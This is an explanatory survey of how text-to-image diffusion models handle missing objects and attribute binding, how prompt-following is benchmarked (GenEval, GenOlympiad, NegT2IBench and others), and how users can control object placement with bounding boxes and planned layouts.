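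In the Attend-and-Excite user study, 65 people compared pictures from four methods and chose the set that best matched each prompt. For prompts with two animals, Attend-and-Excite got 90.7 percent of the votes and plain Stable Diffusion got 2.3 percent. For prompts with coloured objects, Attend-and-Excite got about 77 percent. Since the method changes only how much attention a word receives, this is good evidence that neglected words were a main cause of missing objects in Stable Diffusion v1. Colours improved as a by-product, because in a prompt like "a blue ball" the vector for "ball" already carries some information about "blue".

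The formula also shows which failures the method can't fix. The loss is the same for one apple as for three, because a single apple is enough to give "apples" a high peak. "Left of" has no term in the formula because it is not a subject. In "a street with no cars", a program that treated the noun "cars" as a subject would push for more cars. Chefer and colleagues suggest requiring low attention for negated words, but they did not try it.

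Misplaced attention explains colour errors less well. Feng and colleagues found one picture where attention to "bird" fell on a bear's mouth, and the bear had something like a beak. But in a kitchen scene made with their own method, some attention to "yellow" still fell on the black and white floor, which did not turn yellow. They concluded that the contents of the vectors mattered more in that scene than the attention map did.

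### A signal that something is missing

In newer models, information also flows from the picture back to the words, so Baek and colleagues asked whether a word's vector changes when its object fails to appear. They generated pictures from two-object prompts with FLUX.1-Dev and recorded the key vectors of each object's name during generation. They then trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict from these vectors whether the object is in the finished picture. They had only 822 examples, with equal numbers of present and absent cases for each object. Probes in the early layers did little better than chance, while the best one in the middle layers was right 91 percent of the time.

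They then computed the average difference between the vectors of missing and present objects, and added this "missing" direction to the object words during the first half of generation. Although the direction marks absence, adding it made objects appear more often. Success rose from 81 to 92 percent with two objects and from 18 to 40 percent with six. Subtracting it lowered the six-object rate to 2 percent.

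Part of this gain doesn't depend on the direction chosen, since random directions also raised the six-object figure, to 30 percent. In a more targeted test on 100 pictures with a missing object, steering the missing object's word brought it back in 70 percent of cases, compared with 14 percent when the researchers steered the words for objects already there. As a side effect, steering can produce too many objects, such as several cups when the prompt asks for one.

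When an object was missing from the image, the text describing it had usually still reached the model. Midway through generation, FLUX.1-Dev contained a readable signal that the book was absent, but the model did not normally make enough use of it.

### Does the loss reward correct binding?

Hemmat, Sanian and colleagues (2026), in *ORCA*, make a similar argument about training. They reason that if lost structure were the problem, adding T5 should have solved it, yet the failures persist. They describe the information about which colour belongs to which object as misaligned rather than missing. They argue that T5 preserves it, but in a form shaped by language, and that the denoising loss does not directly reward matching this form to the visual one.

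They tested this by adding a second term to the loss:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{denoising}} + \lambda\,\lVert z(x) - K^\top h\rVert^2$$

The target $z(x)$ summarizes, in 64 numbers by default, how DINOv2 represents the clean training picture. DINOv2 is a network trained on pictures without captions. The vector $h$ comes from inside the image model, and $K$ selects which aspects of $h$ to compare with the target. A small network computes $K$ from the difference between the T5 and CLIP encodings of the caption. This difference is supposed to isolate the structure that CLIP discards. After training, the developers remove the target and the small network, so generating a picture takes no extra computation.

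The share of correct pictures from a model with 458 million parameters changed as follows after 150,000 training steps. REPA, an earlier method, also matches the model to DINOv2, but in the same way for every caption.

| Prompts that test | Ordinary loss | REPA | ORCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One object | 51.6% | 63.8% | 63.4% |
| Two objects | 3.8% | 4.0% | 6.1% |
| Counting | 11.6% | 11.6% | 15.9% |
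| Position | 2.5% | 5.0% | 7.3% |
| Colours on the right objects | 2.3% | 3.0% | 6.8% |

ORCA beats REPA on the compositional prompts but not on single objects, which fits the argument. But the models are tiny and were trained on a small dataset, and they still failed on more than nine in ten of the position and colour-binding prompts. The evidence for the T5–CLIP difference is indirect. Replacing the difference with T5 alone worsened the FID from 17.32 to 19.37, and replacing it with CLIP alone worsened it to 20.03, but FID measures realism, and Hemmat and colleagues trained each version only once. They have not tried the method on a large pretrained model, or on one that uses a vision-language model as its encoder.

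The shape-drawing models of Wang and colleagues learned to place objects correctly from the ordinary denoising loss, with no extra term, although they learned this last, after colours, shapes and the pairing of the two. This counts against a strong version of the claim, since the loss does reward correct relations, at least when every caption states them and the pictures contain little else. On web data, where many captions never mention position, the reward is probably much weaker, and it becomes hard to tell whether errors come from poor captions or from an indirect loss.

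The two groups also disagree about where to intervene. Wang and colleagues suspect that the text encoder is the bottleneck and improving it may matter more than changing the image model. Hemmat and colleagues leave the encoders as they are and change how the image model is trained. Nobody has yet compared the two approaches on the same large model.

### What repairs during generation cost

Methods that intervene during generation are attractive because they don't require retraining the image model. Hong and colleagues timed several of them on one graphics card. Their own method, TIE, edits the CLIP vectors once before denoising starts. It strengthens the words most at risk, moves each colour's vector closer to its object's, and pushes unrelated words apart. TACA rebalances attention between text and picture, and FOCUS steers the path from noise to picture. The colour score, from 0 to 1, comes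 from a model that answers questions about the picture.

| Base model | Method | Seconds per picture | Colour score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL (2023) | none | 9.8 | 0.594 |
| | Attend-and-Excite | 62.7 | 0.593 |
| | TIE | 11.9 | 0.700 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium (2024) | none | 10.3 | 0.784 |
| | FOCUS | 45.6 | 0.787 |
| | TACA | 14.4 | 0.791 |
| | TIE | 10.5 | 0.794 |

Attend-and-Excite made SDXL more than six times slower and did not help. It was designed for an older model, and Hong and colleagues' adaptation of it may partly explain these results. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, every method improved the colour score, but only by about a hundredth of a point or less, and TIE slightly lowered the score for spatial relations. Baek and colleagues' steering method helps more with prompts that contain many objects, raising success with six objects from 24 to 35 percent on the same model.

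None of these experiments covers the strongest models of 2026. TIE would need changes to run on Qwen-Image-2.0 or MOSS-Image, because neither uses CLIP as its text encoder. Attend-and-Excite needs the model's attention maps and gradients, which commercial services don't give their users. Developers, who have full access, can instead train the model further with reinforcement learning, rewarding pictures that match their prompts. This doesn't make users wait longer for a picture.

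## How well do current models follow prompts, and how is that measured?

The best image models of 2026 rarely get a simple prompt wrong, but they fail most prompts that set exact and demanding conditions. *UniGenBench++* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that Google's Nano Banana Pro met about 94 percent of the requirements in its test prompts. On the much harder prompts in *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026), the same model got everything right only 23.9 percent of the time. The two scores also measure different things, since the first counts each requirement met and the second counts only the cases where everything was right.

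### Similarity scores

The cheapest measure is CLIPScore. It uses CLIP, the same model that supplied Stable Diffusion v1 with its text encoder. CLIP turns the whole prompt into one list of numbers $t$ and the picture into another list $v$, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(t,v)=\frac{t\cdot v}{\lVert t\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

A higher CLIPScore means a closer match between image and prompt. The formula doesn't score colour, number or position separately, so a red cube to the right of a blue ball can score almost as well for "a red cube left of a blue ball" as a correct picture. CLIPScore also has no natural pass mark. In *GenEval*, Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt (2023) chose the best threshold for each type of prompt, but on counting prompts CLIPScore still agreed with people 22 percentage points less often than their own method did.

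### Object detectors

That method, GenEval, uses 553 short prompts such as "a photo of three apples". Each prompt tests one of six things: a single object, two objects, a count from two to four, a colour, a position, or two objects in different colours. The grading works like this:

1. A detector trained on photographs of 80 everyday kinds of object draws a box and an outline around each object it recognises.
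2. For a count, the program compares the number of boxes with the number in the prompt.
3. For a position, it compares the centres of the two boxes, which must be a minimum distance apart.
4. For a colour, it cuts out the object, paints the background grey and has CLIP pick the best-fitting colour name.
5. The picture passes only if every element is right.

Unlike CLIPScore, this detector-based check shows which element failed. But background showing through a hole in an object can cause errors in the colour check. Overlapping objects of the same kind may merge into one box, and the detector works poorly on clip art. *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) adds the case of a suitcase under a table, where the boxes overlap so much that a correct picture would probably fail.

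In 2023, the errors in automatic scoring seemed tolerable. GenEval's judgments matched those of human annotators on 83 percent of pictures and CLIPScore's on 80 percent, while two annotators agreed with each other on 88 percent. The best model that Ghosh and colleagues tested scored 61 percent on GenEval.

### Question lists

Detectors can check only what someone has programmed them to check. A more flexible approach uses a language model to break the prompt into short questions and a vision-language model, called the judge, to answer them by looking at the picture. If the prompt is "a red cube left of a blue ball" and the picture has the correct objects and colours but the cube is on the right, the judge should answer "no" only to the question about position.

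| Question | Judge's probability of "yes" | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a cube? | 0.99 | pass |
| Is the cube red? | 0.95 | pass |
| Is there a ball? | 0.98 | pass |
| Is the ball blue? | 0.90 | pass |
| Is the cube left of the ball? | 0.10 | fail |

TIFA, an early method of this kind, reports the share of questions passed, here 80 percent. A strict rule gives the picture zero because one requirement failed. Davidsonian Scene Graph also records which questions depend on others. If there were no ball, the questions about its colour and position would fail automatically, so the judge couldn't pass them based on another blue object. VQAScore replaces the list with a single question that contains the whole prompt.

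Kamath and colleagues' method, Soft-TIFA, keeps the probabilities. In this example, the five probabilities have an ordinary average of 0.78. Their geometric mean, the fifth root of their product, is 0.61 because one low value reduces it more than it reduces the ordinary average. Researchers use the geometric mean to estimate success on whole prompts, though it is more lenient than the strict rule.

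All of these methods depend on the judge's accuracy. In *Who Evaluates the Evaluations?*, Saxon and colleagues (2024) paired each prompt with a set of increasingly wrong images and tested whether the metrics ranked them correctly. TIFA, Davidsonian Scene Graph and similar methods did not do significantly better than CLIPScore, particularly on naturally occurring errors.

Judge models have improved since then, but they still make more mistakes than people. For UniGenBench++, five annotators and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro each judged whether a picture met one requirement, in 1,200 cases. Gemini agreed with the human majority in 86 percent of cases, while a single annotator agreed with the majority of the other four in about 95 percent. Gemini did best on style (90 percent) and worst on logical reasoning (80 percent), where the annotators also agreed least. Of its 168 disagreements with the majority,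 about half involved combined conditions, or relations and actions that were hard to read. Another 21 came from subjective or overly vague requirements, which a better judge might not settle either.

These errors hardly affected the ranking of models. Gemini and the annotators put ten models in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.96 and the same top three. They disagreed most about FLUX.2-dev, which the annotators placed fourth and Gemini sixth. Mistakes about single images partly cancel out over many prompts. They matter more when developers use the scores as training rewards, because the model then learns from each judgment.

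### How GenEval went out of date

GenEval became a standard test, and by Hu and colleagues' account its scores have risen from 0.61 in 2023 to about 0.90 for recent models. The detector has stayed the same. Kamath and colleagues collected more than 23,000 human judgments on pictures from eight models and compared them with GenEval's verdicts. These are some of the results for the original prompts, in percent:

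| Model | GenEval's score | Human score |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6 | 77.0 |
| Bagel | 78.8 | 87.7 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 |

The gap between GenEval scores and human ratings reaches 17.7 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, the first Nano Banana. The model ranks below Bagel on GenEval but first in human ratings. Papers often claim progress based on gains of two or three points, so an error this large can easily reverse a conclusion. With rewritten prompts, Gemini scored 96.7 percent in human ratings, which leaves almost no room for improvement.

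Kamath and colleagues call this benchmark drift. They attribute it to the detector being trained on ordinary photographs, while generated images have moved further and further from what it can judge reliably.

Some of the gap would have appeared even if the detector had stayed just as accurate. If it misjudged 17 percent of both correct and wrong pictures, a model that is right 42.5 percent of the time would score about 45, because wrong passes would make up for wrong failures. A model that is right 93.1 percent of the time would score only about 78, because it makes too few bad pictures for wrong passes to compensate. These results are close to the real scores of 44.8 and 75.4. The assumption is crude, and 17 percent is probably too high, because GenEval disagreed with people on only 9 percent of the pictures on which annotators were unanimous. Still, it shows that a grader with a constant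 error rate can score weak models accurately and strong models too low.

*EPIC* (Mun, Cho and Ok, 2026) also found evidence that GenEval fails correct pictures. The paper's system, which checks each picture against the prompt and then edits or redraws it, scored 90.0 on GenEval. When GPT-5.5 rechecked the 227 pictures that GenEval had failed, it judged 190 of them correct, including all 16 failures on prompts that only asked for two objects. If GPT-5.5 was right and every picture that passed deserved to, the true score would be about 98. This figure is rough because the audit didn't cover the passes and GPT-5.5 also makes mistakes.

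*Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (November 2026) still uses the old detector to score its models on GenEval.

GenEval 2, the proposed replacement, makes prompts harder by adding requirements. It counts each object, attribute, number and relation as one "atom", so "three pink pigs jumping over a sheep" has five. Its 800 prompts are split evenly across eight levels, from three atoms to ten. In the human grading, the best models got 85.3 percent of atoms right, but no model got more than 35.8 percent of whole prompts right. These results fit together well, since a model with an independent 85.3 percent chance of success on each atom would complete about 62 percent of three-atom prompts, 20 percent of ten-atom prompts and 38 percent overall.

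### Prompts chosen because models fail them

Hu and colleagues wanted prompts that are hard because of what they ask for, rather than because they list many objects. GenOlympiad has 801 prompts, with a median length of 169 words, on nine axes:

- quantity and precision
- latent computation, where the model has to work out something that the prompt doesn't state
- physical consistency
- spatial and 3D reasoning
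- text fidelity
- symbolic systems, such as circuits and sheet music
- long-range consistency, for example a character's clothes across the panels of a comic
- counterfactual instructions
- world knowledge

One prompt asks for a compass on a boat with its needle pointing at the setting sun. Another asks for 23 dice that add up to 131, which means that at least 16 of them must show a six. The dice picture goes through these steps:

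1. A judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, answers easy questions, such as whether the picture shows many dice with their top faces visible. If any answer is no, the picture scores zero.
2. The system draws a box around each die, and the judge checks whether the boxes are right. If they aren't, the system tries again.
3. Ordinary code counts the boxes and adds up the numbers on the dice.
4. The strict score gives credit only if both the count and the total are right. The relaxed score gives part of the credit for one of them.

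Grounding means drawing boxes or lines on the picture, and 557 of the tasks need it. On 117 hard questions of this type, the judge agreed with people 68.4 percent of the time without grounding and 91.5 percent with it. Agreement was 95.3 percent over all 365 questions in the human study, including easy ones.

| System | Strict score | Relaxed score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, writing code | 40.5 | 56.1 |
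| GPT-5.6 Sol, writing code | 37.5 | 52.4 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 23.9 | 40.0 |
| Seedream 5.0 Pro | 15.1 | 28.4 |
| GPT-Image-2.5 | 14.9 | 29.6 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 12.4 | 25.4 |
| FLUX.2 dev (open weights) | 3.5 | 10.3 |

The top two systems are not image models. They are OpenAI language models that write a web page whose code draws the picture. This suits tasks where the hard part is working out what to draw. On latent computation, GPT-6 Astra has a strict score of 58.4, against 38.1 for Nano Banana Pro and 6.5 for GPT-Image-2.5, OpenAI's image model. The coding models also had internet access, and their pictures are plainer. On a ten-point scale of visual appeal, another judge model gave GPT-6 Astra 4.61 and GPT-Image-2.5 5.51. (Having GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite the prompts also helped GPT-Image-2.5 a great deal, but a second rewriting model made almost no difference.)

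Small differences in the table mean little. When Hu and colleagues ran GPT-Image-2.5 a second time, its strict score fell from 14.9 to 14.2, so the test can't separate it from Seedream 5.0 Pro.

The way the test was built also affects the scores. It includes only prompts on which five existing models did badly enough, and the paper acknowledges that this may lower those models' scores. Nano Banana 2 was one of the five and Nano Banana Pro was not, so the real gap between them may be smaller than the gap in their scores. GPT-Image-2.5 was not one of the five either, but the hand-written examples that guided the choice of prompts were typical failures of its predecessor, GPT-Image-2, and it may share some of the same weaknesses.

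If grounding keeps failing, the system drops the task from that model's score. This happens more often with weaker models, sometimes because their images contain unreadable text or the wrong objects. The weakest models' scores may therefore be too high.

### Votes and Elo ratings

Public arenas leave the grading to users. A visitor sees two pictures made from the same prompt by unnamed models and picks the better one. The site turns many such votes into ratings, often with a version of the Elo system from chess. In the standard formula, the expected chance that model A beats model B is

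$$E_A=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

where $R_A$ and $R_B$ are their ratings. With a lead of 100 points, A should win 64 percent of the votes. After each vote, A's rating changes by $K(S_A-E_A)$, where $S_A$ is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and $K$ sets the size of the step. Beating a much stronger model therefore raises the rating more than beating a weak one.

Like other overall rankings, ratings based on votes combine how accurately an image follows the prompt with how good it looks. If a prompt asks for 35 objects, few voters will count them before choosing an image. Ratings also only compare models with each other, so they can't show that every model fails on a certain kind of prompt.

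Hu and colleagues found a strong correlation between relaxed GenOlympiad scores and ratings in three arenas. This is partly to be expected, because the comparison runs from small, old models to the newest commercial ones, which are better at nearly everything. Near the top, the two measures can rank models differently. Nano Banana Pro leads the image models on GenOlympiad but is only in the middle of the arena rankings.

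### Prompts that say what to leave out

Most of these tests check whether something is in the picture, but *NegT2IBench* (Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can leave something out. Its 4,800 prompts include pairs such as "a red cup" and "a non-red cup". The cup must appear in both cases, so a model can't pass by omitting it.

Nine of the eleven open-weight model configurations tested did worse on a single negated statement than on a single positive one. Average accuracy on colour fell from 85.0 to 31.3 percent when the statement was negated. If a prompt asks for a cup that isn't red, for example, a model that ignored the colour phrase would probably do better than that, since most cups aren't red. The word "red" seems to make red cups more likely even when the prompt rules them out. Across all prompts, the picture showed exactly what the prompt had forbidden for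 41.5 percent of the failed statements.

The effect of negation varies between models and between kinds of statement. FLUX.2-dev dropped from 76.3 to 42.6 percent, while Janus-Pro-7B stayed at about 55 percent. Negating "near" or "far from" made almost no difference. Negated statements are easier to satisfy by accident, and some passed only because the program couldn't determine which of two objects was in front. The study doesn't include the leading commercial models.

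Negation also makes judge models less reliable. When Elfatairy and colleagues changed a question from "is the bench wooden?" to "is the bench non-wooden?", all eight judge models agreed less with people. Agreement fell by 1.3 to 18.8 points on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect agreement.

For this reason they graded the pictures with detectors, using much newer ones than GenEval's. Their system scored 72.0 on the same scale, close to the best judge model's 74.3 with positively worded questions. The score may be slightly inflated, because they tuned some of the thresholds on 140 of the 600 pictures used in the comparison. But it suggests that GenEval's problems come more from its ageing components than from its use of detectors.

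### Why the same model can score 85 and 3

Four of these research groups tested FLUX.2-Klein-9B, a small open model, which makes it possible to compare the tests directly.

| Test | What the score counts | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GenEval | whole pictures, one or two kinds of object | 85.0 |
| UniGenBench++ | single requirements | 82.1 |
| UniGenBench++ | whole prompts | 61.2 |
| GenEval 2 | single atoms | 79.1 |
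| GenEval 2 | whole prompts (geometric mean) | 34.2 |
| NegT2IBench | whole pictures, most with negation | 26.6 |
| GenOlympiad | relaxed | 9.6 |
| GenOlympiad | strict | 2.9 |

On both tests that report the two figures, the score is lower when an image must meet every requirement in a prompt than when each requirement is counted separately. The drop is larger on GenEval 2 because its prompts contain more requirements. According to Mun and colleagues, the model's whole-prompt score on GenEval 2 falls from 63 for prompts with three requirements to 17 for prompts with ten.

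Nano Banana Pro meets nearly 93 percent of the requirements in UniGenBench++'s short English prompts, which have about three requirements each. If its errors were independent, it would fully satisfy about 80 percent of those prompts. Strict grading therefore explains only a small part of the gap between 94 and 23.9. Most of the gap comes from the choice of prompts, since UniGenBench++ covers a broad range of requests and GenOlympiad keeps only those that several strong models failed.

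Language models wrote the UniGenBench++ prompts and helped write GenOlympiad's, so neither set is a sample of what people type, and neither score measures how often an ordinary user gets the picture they asked for.

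## How can a user control where things go?

Prompts leave most positions unspecified, even for a model that follows every prompt. *TOGBench* (2026) notes that two pictures can satisfy the same prompt with their objects in very different places. *ReCo* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) points out that adding phrases such as "top left" makes a prompt long without making it precise.

The usual alternative is a bounding box, a rectangle around the object given by its top-left and bottom-right corners. The box for a red chair might run from 0.1 to 0.4 across and from 0.5 to 0.9 down, measured as fractions of the picture from its top-left corner. Methods differ mainly in how they feed these four numbers to a model that learned from captions.

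### Coordinates as vocabulary

ReCo puts the box's coordinates into the prompt. Yang and colleagues divided the width and height of the picture into 1,000 steps and gave Stable Diffusion v1.4 new tokens for them. The chair's box becomes four tokens, for 100, 500, 400 and 900, followed by a description such as "a red wooden chair". The prompt starts with an ordinary description of the whole picture, and the user can then add as many boxes as fit within the limit, which they raised from 77 tokens to 616. To teach the model the new tokens, they fine-tuned the text encoder and the denoising network together on photographs with boxes, using the usual denoising loss.

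Yang and colleagues also fine-tuned a version that received position words instead of position tokens. They then used an object detector to check how closely the objects in each version's pictures matched the requested boxes. On a scale from 0 to 100, the version with words scored 2.3 and the version with tokens scored 32.0. Real photographs scored only 36.8 because the detector makes mistakes. Part of the gap between the versions was unavoidable, since a phrase like "large square in the top left" doesn't specify an exact box. But the tokens also helped with things that words can express. In a human evaluation, ReCo beat the ordinary model by 19 percentage points on counts and 17 on spatial relations.

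### Layers that start at zero

ReCo changes the model's original weights, which risks damaging what it already knows. Li, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *GLIGEN*, froze those weights and added a new attention layer to each transformer block of the network. For every box, GLIGEN builds a grounding token, which combines the text encoder's numbers for "a red chair" with the coordinates. The new layer lets the image features draw on these tokens:

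$$v' = v + \beta\tanh(\gamma)\,S([v,h])$$

Here $v$ holds the image features, $h$ holds the grounding tokens, and $S$ is the attention layer's output at the image positions. The gate $\gamma$ starts at 0. Since $\tanh(0)=0$, the model at first works exactly as it did without the new layer. Training then moves $\gamma$ away from zero, because the chair's location makes the noise easier to predict.

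The other factor, $\beta$, is normally 1. Setting it to 0 partway through generation switches the new layers off, so the boxes guide the arrangement as it forms and the original model fills in the details. GLIGEN can also place kinds of object that had no boxes in its training data, because it encodes their names with the same text encoder as the captions. But *ReGround* (2024) found that the new layers can make the model omit parts of the text description.

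A box says little about shape. To fix a dancer's pose or the outline of a building, a user needs something more like a drawing. ControlNet, which Zhang, Rao and Agrawala (2023), in *Adding Conditional Control to Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, introduced, accepts maps of edges, depth or body poses, as well as rough scribbles. It locks Stable Diffusion and trains a copy of the first half of its U-Net, plus the middle block, to read the map. For a single block, the calculation is

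$$y = F(x) + Z_2\big(F'(x + Z_1(c))\big)$$

where $x$ is the block's input, $c$ is the encoded map, $F$ is the locked block and $F'$ is its trainable copy. $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ are small layers whose weights all start at zero, so the second term is zero when training begins. These layers can still learn, because changing the weights of $Z_2$ changes the output as long as its input isn't zero.

This caution matters because datasets for a particular kind of map usually have about 100,000 pictures, 50,000 times fewer than in the dataset behind Stable Diffusion. Fine-tuning the whole model on so few could erase much of what it had learned. ControlNet produces good-looking pictures throughout training, but at first they don't match the map. They start to match it abruptly, at step 6,133 in one run. The developers also blanked out half of the prompts during training so that the copy would learn to recognise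 content from the map alone.

### Steering without training

A third approach leaves the model as it is and corrects the picture during generation. Bansal, Chu and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Guidance for Diffusion Models*, do this with an ordinary object detector. At each step:

1. The network estimates the noise in the latent image $z_t$.
2. The program uses that estimate to predict the finished latent image:

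$$\hat z_0 = \frac{z_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

3. The decoder turns this prediction into pixels, and the detector $f$ examines it. A loss $\ell$ measures how far the result is from the requested boxes and object names, $c$.
4. The program adds the gradient of that loss to the noise estimate:

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t) + s(t)\,\nabla_{z_t}\,\ell\big(c, f(\hat z_0)\big)$$

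5. It takes the denoising step with $\hat\epsilon$ in place of the original estimate.

The gradient points towards a higher loss, but the program removes the estimated noise, so the picture moves towards a lower loss. The factor $s(t)$ sets the strength. Step 2 is there because detectors learn from clean photographs and give poor feedback on noisy ones.

The method works with any detector that can supply a gradient, but it is slow. For box control, Bansal and colleagues repeated each denoising step three times, adding fresh noise in between. The settings also need separate tuning for each detector. The paper illustrates box control with sample pictures but gives no success rate.

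Chen, Laina and Vedaldi (2023), in *Training-Free Layout Control with Cross-Attention Guidance*, replace the detector with the model's own attention maps. Attend-and-Excite raised a neglected word's attention anywhere in the picture, whereas this method tries to move it into the box $B$. For a word $i$, the loss is

$$E = \left(1 - \frac{\sum_{u\in B}A_{ui}}{\sum_u A_{ui}}\right)^2$$

where $A_{ui}$ is the weight that position $u$ gives to the word. If 30 percent of the weight for "chair" is inside the box, $E$ is 0.49, and at 90 percent it is 0.01. The program adjusts the latent image to lower $E$ during the first ten steps, when the arrangement takes shape.

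On prompts that relate two objects, steering raised the share of pictures with both objects from 27.4 to 38.8 percent. Among those pictures, it raised the share with the right relation from 59.8 to 96.9 percent. Generation took about eight seconds instead of four. But GLIGEN's trained layers place objects much more accurately. On one detector-based test, steering raised Stable Diffusion's score from 19.2 to 35.7, while GLIGEN scored 62.8 alone and 65.1 with steering. Chen and colleagues also found that stronger steering holds objects more tightly inside their boxes but eventually makes the pictures look worse.

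### How close is the drawn box?

The standard measure of placement is intersection over union, or IoU. It divides the area that two boxes share by the total area they cover together:

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{\text{area of overlap}}{\text{area of union}}$$

Suppose the user places the chair's box from 0.1 to 0.4 across and 0.5 to 0.9 down, and the model draws the chair at the right height but from 0.2 to 0.5 across. Each box has an area of 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. They overlap from 0.2 to 0.4 across, an area of 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. The union is 0.12 + 0.12 − 0.08 = 0.16, so shifting the chair by a third of its width halves the IoU from 1 to 0.08 / 0.16 = 0.5.

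*Benchmarking Layout-Guided Diffusion Models through Unified Semantic-Spatial Evaluation* (Parolari, Faccioli and Ballan, 2026) uses IoU to compare five models that accept boxes, with plain Stable Diffusion as a baseline. The closed set has 3,328 artificial prompts, with boxes that a program placed, and tests skills such as colours, relations, small boxes and overlapping boxes. The open set has 3,319 human captions of real photographs, with boxes around the objects the captions mention. Each model made eight pictures per prompt.

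For each requested object, a detector picks its most confident match, and the layout score measures how often the IoU reaches each of a series of thresholds from 0 to 1. For a single box, this score is close to the IoU. The text score is the share of TIFA questions passed. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two, which penalizes a gap between them. A model with 0.8 for text and 0.2 for layout gets 0.32, while an ordinary average would give 0.5.

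| Model | How it uses the boxes | Closed set | Open set |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIGC | training with layouts | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| BoxDiff | GLIGEN plus steering | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| GLIGEN | trained layers | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| Attention Refocusing | GLIGEN plus steering | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Cross-Attention Guidance (Chen and colleagues) | steering only | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| Stable Diffusion | ignores them | 0.25 | 0.45 |

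Most errors came from layout rather than text, and every model did worse as the number of objects grew. Training with boxes clearly beats steering alone. Adding BoxDiff's steering to GLIGEN helps on artificial layouts but not on real ones, perhaps because real layouts are closer to what GLIGEN would draw anyway.

These are all old models, and box control doesn't transfer easily to new ones. The problem, as *ControlRef* (2026) describes it, is that recent models such as FLUX.2 process text and image tokens together with shared parameters. One earlier attempt to add box control to this type of network used a separate branch for the layout, which added many parameters.

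### Letting a language model draw the boxes

Few people want to type coordinates, so in a plan-then-draw system a language model reads the request and writes the boxes, and an image model fills them in. *LLM-grounded Diffusion* (2023), an early system of this kind, instructs the language model to write one box per object, with no overlaps and nothing beyond the edge of a 512 by 512 picture. The language model also writes a separate description of the background. In one worked example, the caption asks for a living room without chairs, and the background description leaves the chairs out. This helps because image models handle negation badly.

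*Think, Plan, Paint* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) presents ATLAS, which does all of this within one model. ATLAS first writes out its reasoning about the objects, their number and their relations. Then it writes a label and four position tokens for each object, much as in ReCo. Finally, it denoises a picture while attending to the prompt, the reasoning and the boxes. The user can inspect the plan and move a box before the picture is made. After ordinary training, the developers used reinforcement learning with several rewards, one of which depends on the IoU between planned and drawn boxes.

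The written reasoning improves the plans. In a rule-based check of the boxes on 500 prompts with entangled conditions, reasoning raised the 7-billion-parameter version's score from 32.4 to 48.7 percent and the 80-billion-parameter version's from 64.4 to 73.9 percent. ATLAS also follows its boxes well. The developers took objects that it had drawn correctly, moved each box to an adjacent position that didn't overlap the old one, and generated the picture again. In 88 to 90 percent of cases, depending on the detector, the object's IoU with the new box was above 0.5, a threshold that the misplaced chair above would just miss.

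For ordinary spatial requests, though, a visible plan may not be necessary. On the same 500 prompts, pictures from the larger ATLAS scored 91.2, compared with 69.4 for the model it builds on, but Nano Banana Pro scored 95.3 from the text alone. The comparison may even favour ATLAS, because the model that graded the pictures also wrote the layouts and reasoning in ATLAS's training data.

When such a system fails, the cause is often the plan. *The Plan, Not the Decoder* (2026) examined GoT-R1, another model that writes its boxes first, and found that 94 percent of the generated layouts had the planned relation. Replacing the model's plans with correct ones that had well-separated boxes raised spatial accuracy by 13.3 percentage points. Checking each plan by rule and retrying after a failure added 5 points. But when the boxes contradicted the text, the model tended to duplicate or fuse objects.

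*SpatialGuard* (Qian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) continues checking after the picture exists. Its system plans a scene in three dimensions, with a position, size and direction for each object and settings for the camera. A critic compares the picture with the prompt and the plan. The system then repairs the part that failed, for instance by moving an object or raising the camera, and draws the picture again.

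MOSS-Image receives coordinates as part of a long written specification. According to the *MOSS-Image Technical Report*, absolute coordinates measured from the centre of the picture carry over to unfamiliar picture sizes better than relative ones on a scale from 0 to 1,000. If a user changes a box, the model generates a new picture from the text, because it can't take the old picture as input.

### Obeying the layout and satisfying the request

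If the image model follows the plan, the result depends on how good the plan is. *When Do Spatial Plans Help Text-to-Image Generation?* (Han and Zhang, 2026) tested this in November 2026 with Qwen-Image and an adapter, a small set of extra weights that lets the model accept a region for each object. Each of the 192 requests named two objects and a direction, such as a white toy car above a yellow one. One set of layouts came from a language model, and another from a fixed rule that always placed two equal squares on the correct sides, with a gap of 20 percent of the picture between them.

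The loose criterion requires exactly the right objects, fully visible, with their centres in the right order. The strict one also requires a gap between them of at least 5 percent of the picture's width or height.

| Layout | Loose successes (of 192) | Strict successes (of 192) |
|---|---|---|
| None, direct generation | 187 | 152 |
| None, with the adapter loaded | 186 | 166 |
| Predicted by a language model | 172 | 169 |
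| Made by the fixed rule | 190 | 190 |

The predicted layouts had 15 fewer successes than direct generation by the loose criterion, but 17 more by the strict one, because they kept the objects apart. Planning therefore helped only if the user cares about the gap between objects. The rule did best on both criteria, but it only had to place two objects in one direction, which is easy, and it couldn't lay out a scene like a crowded street.

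The language model put its boxes on the correct sides. In a separate check of 512 requests, all of its plans had the correct direction. Of the 23 strict failures with predicted layouts, 20 occurred because objects were missing, malformed or unreadable, or had the wrong attributes. So a plan can put boxes on the correct sides and still make them hard for the image model to fill. Han and Zhang swapped the sizes and centres of the predicted and rule-made boxes, but found no stable explanation.

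An uninformative layout does more damage. In a small exploratory test with 32 requests, the adapter met the strict criterion 27 times without regions, but 6 times when both objects had the whole picture as their region.

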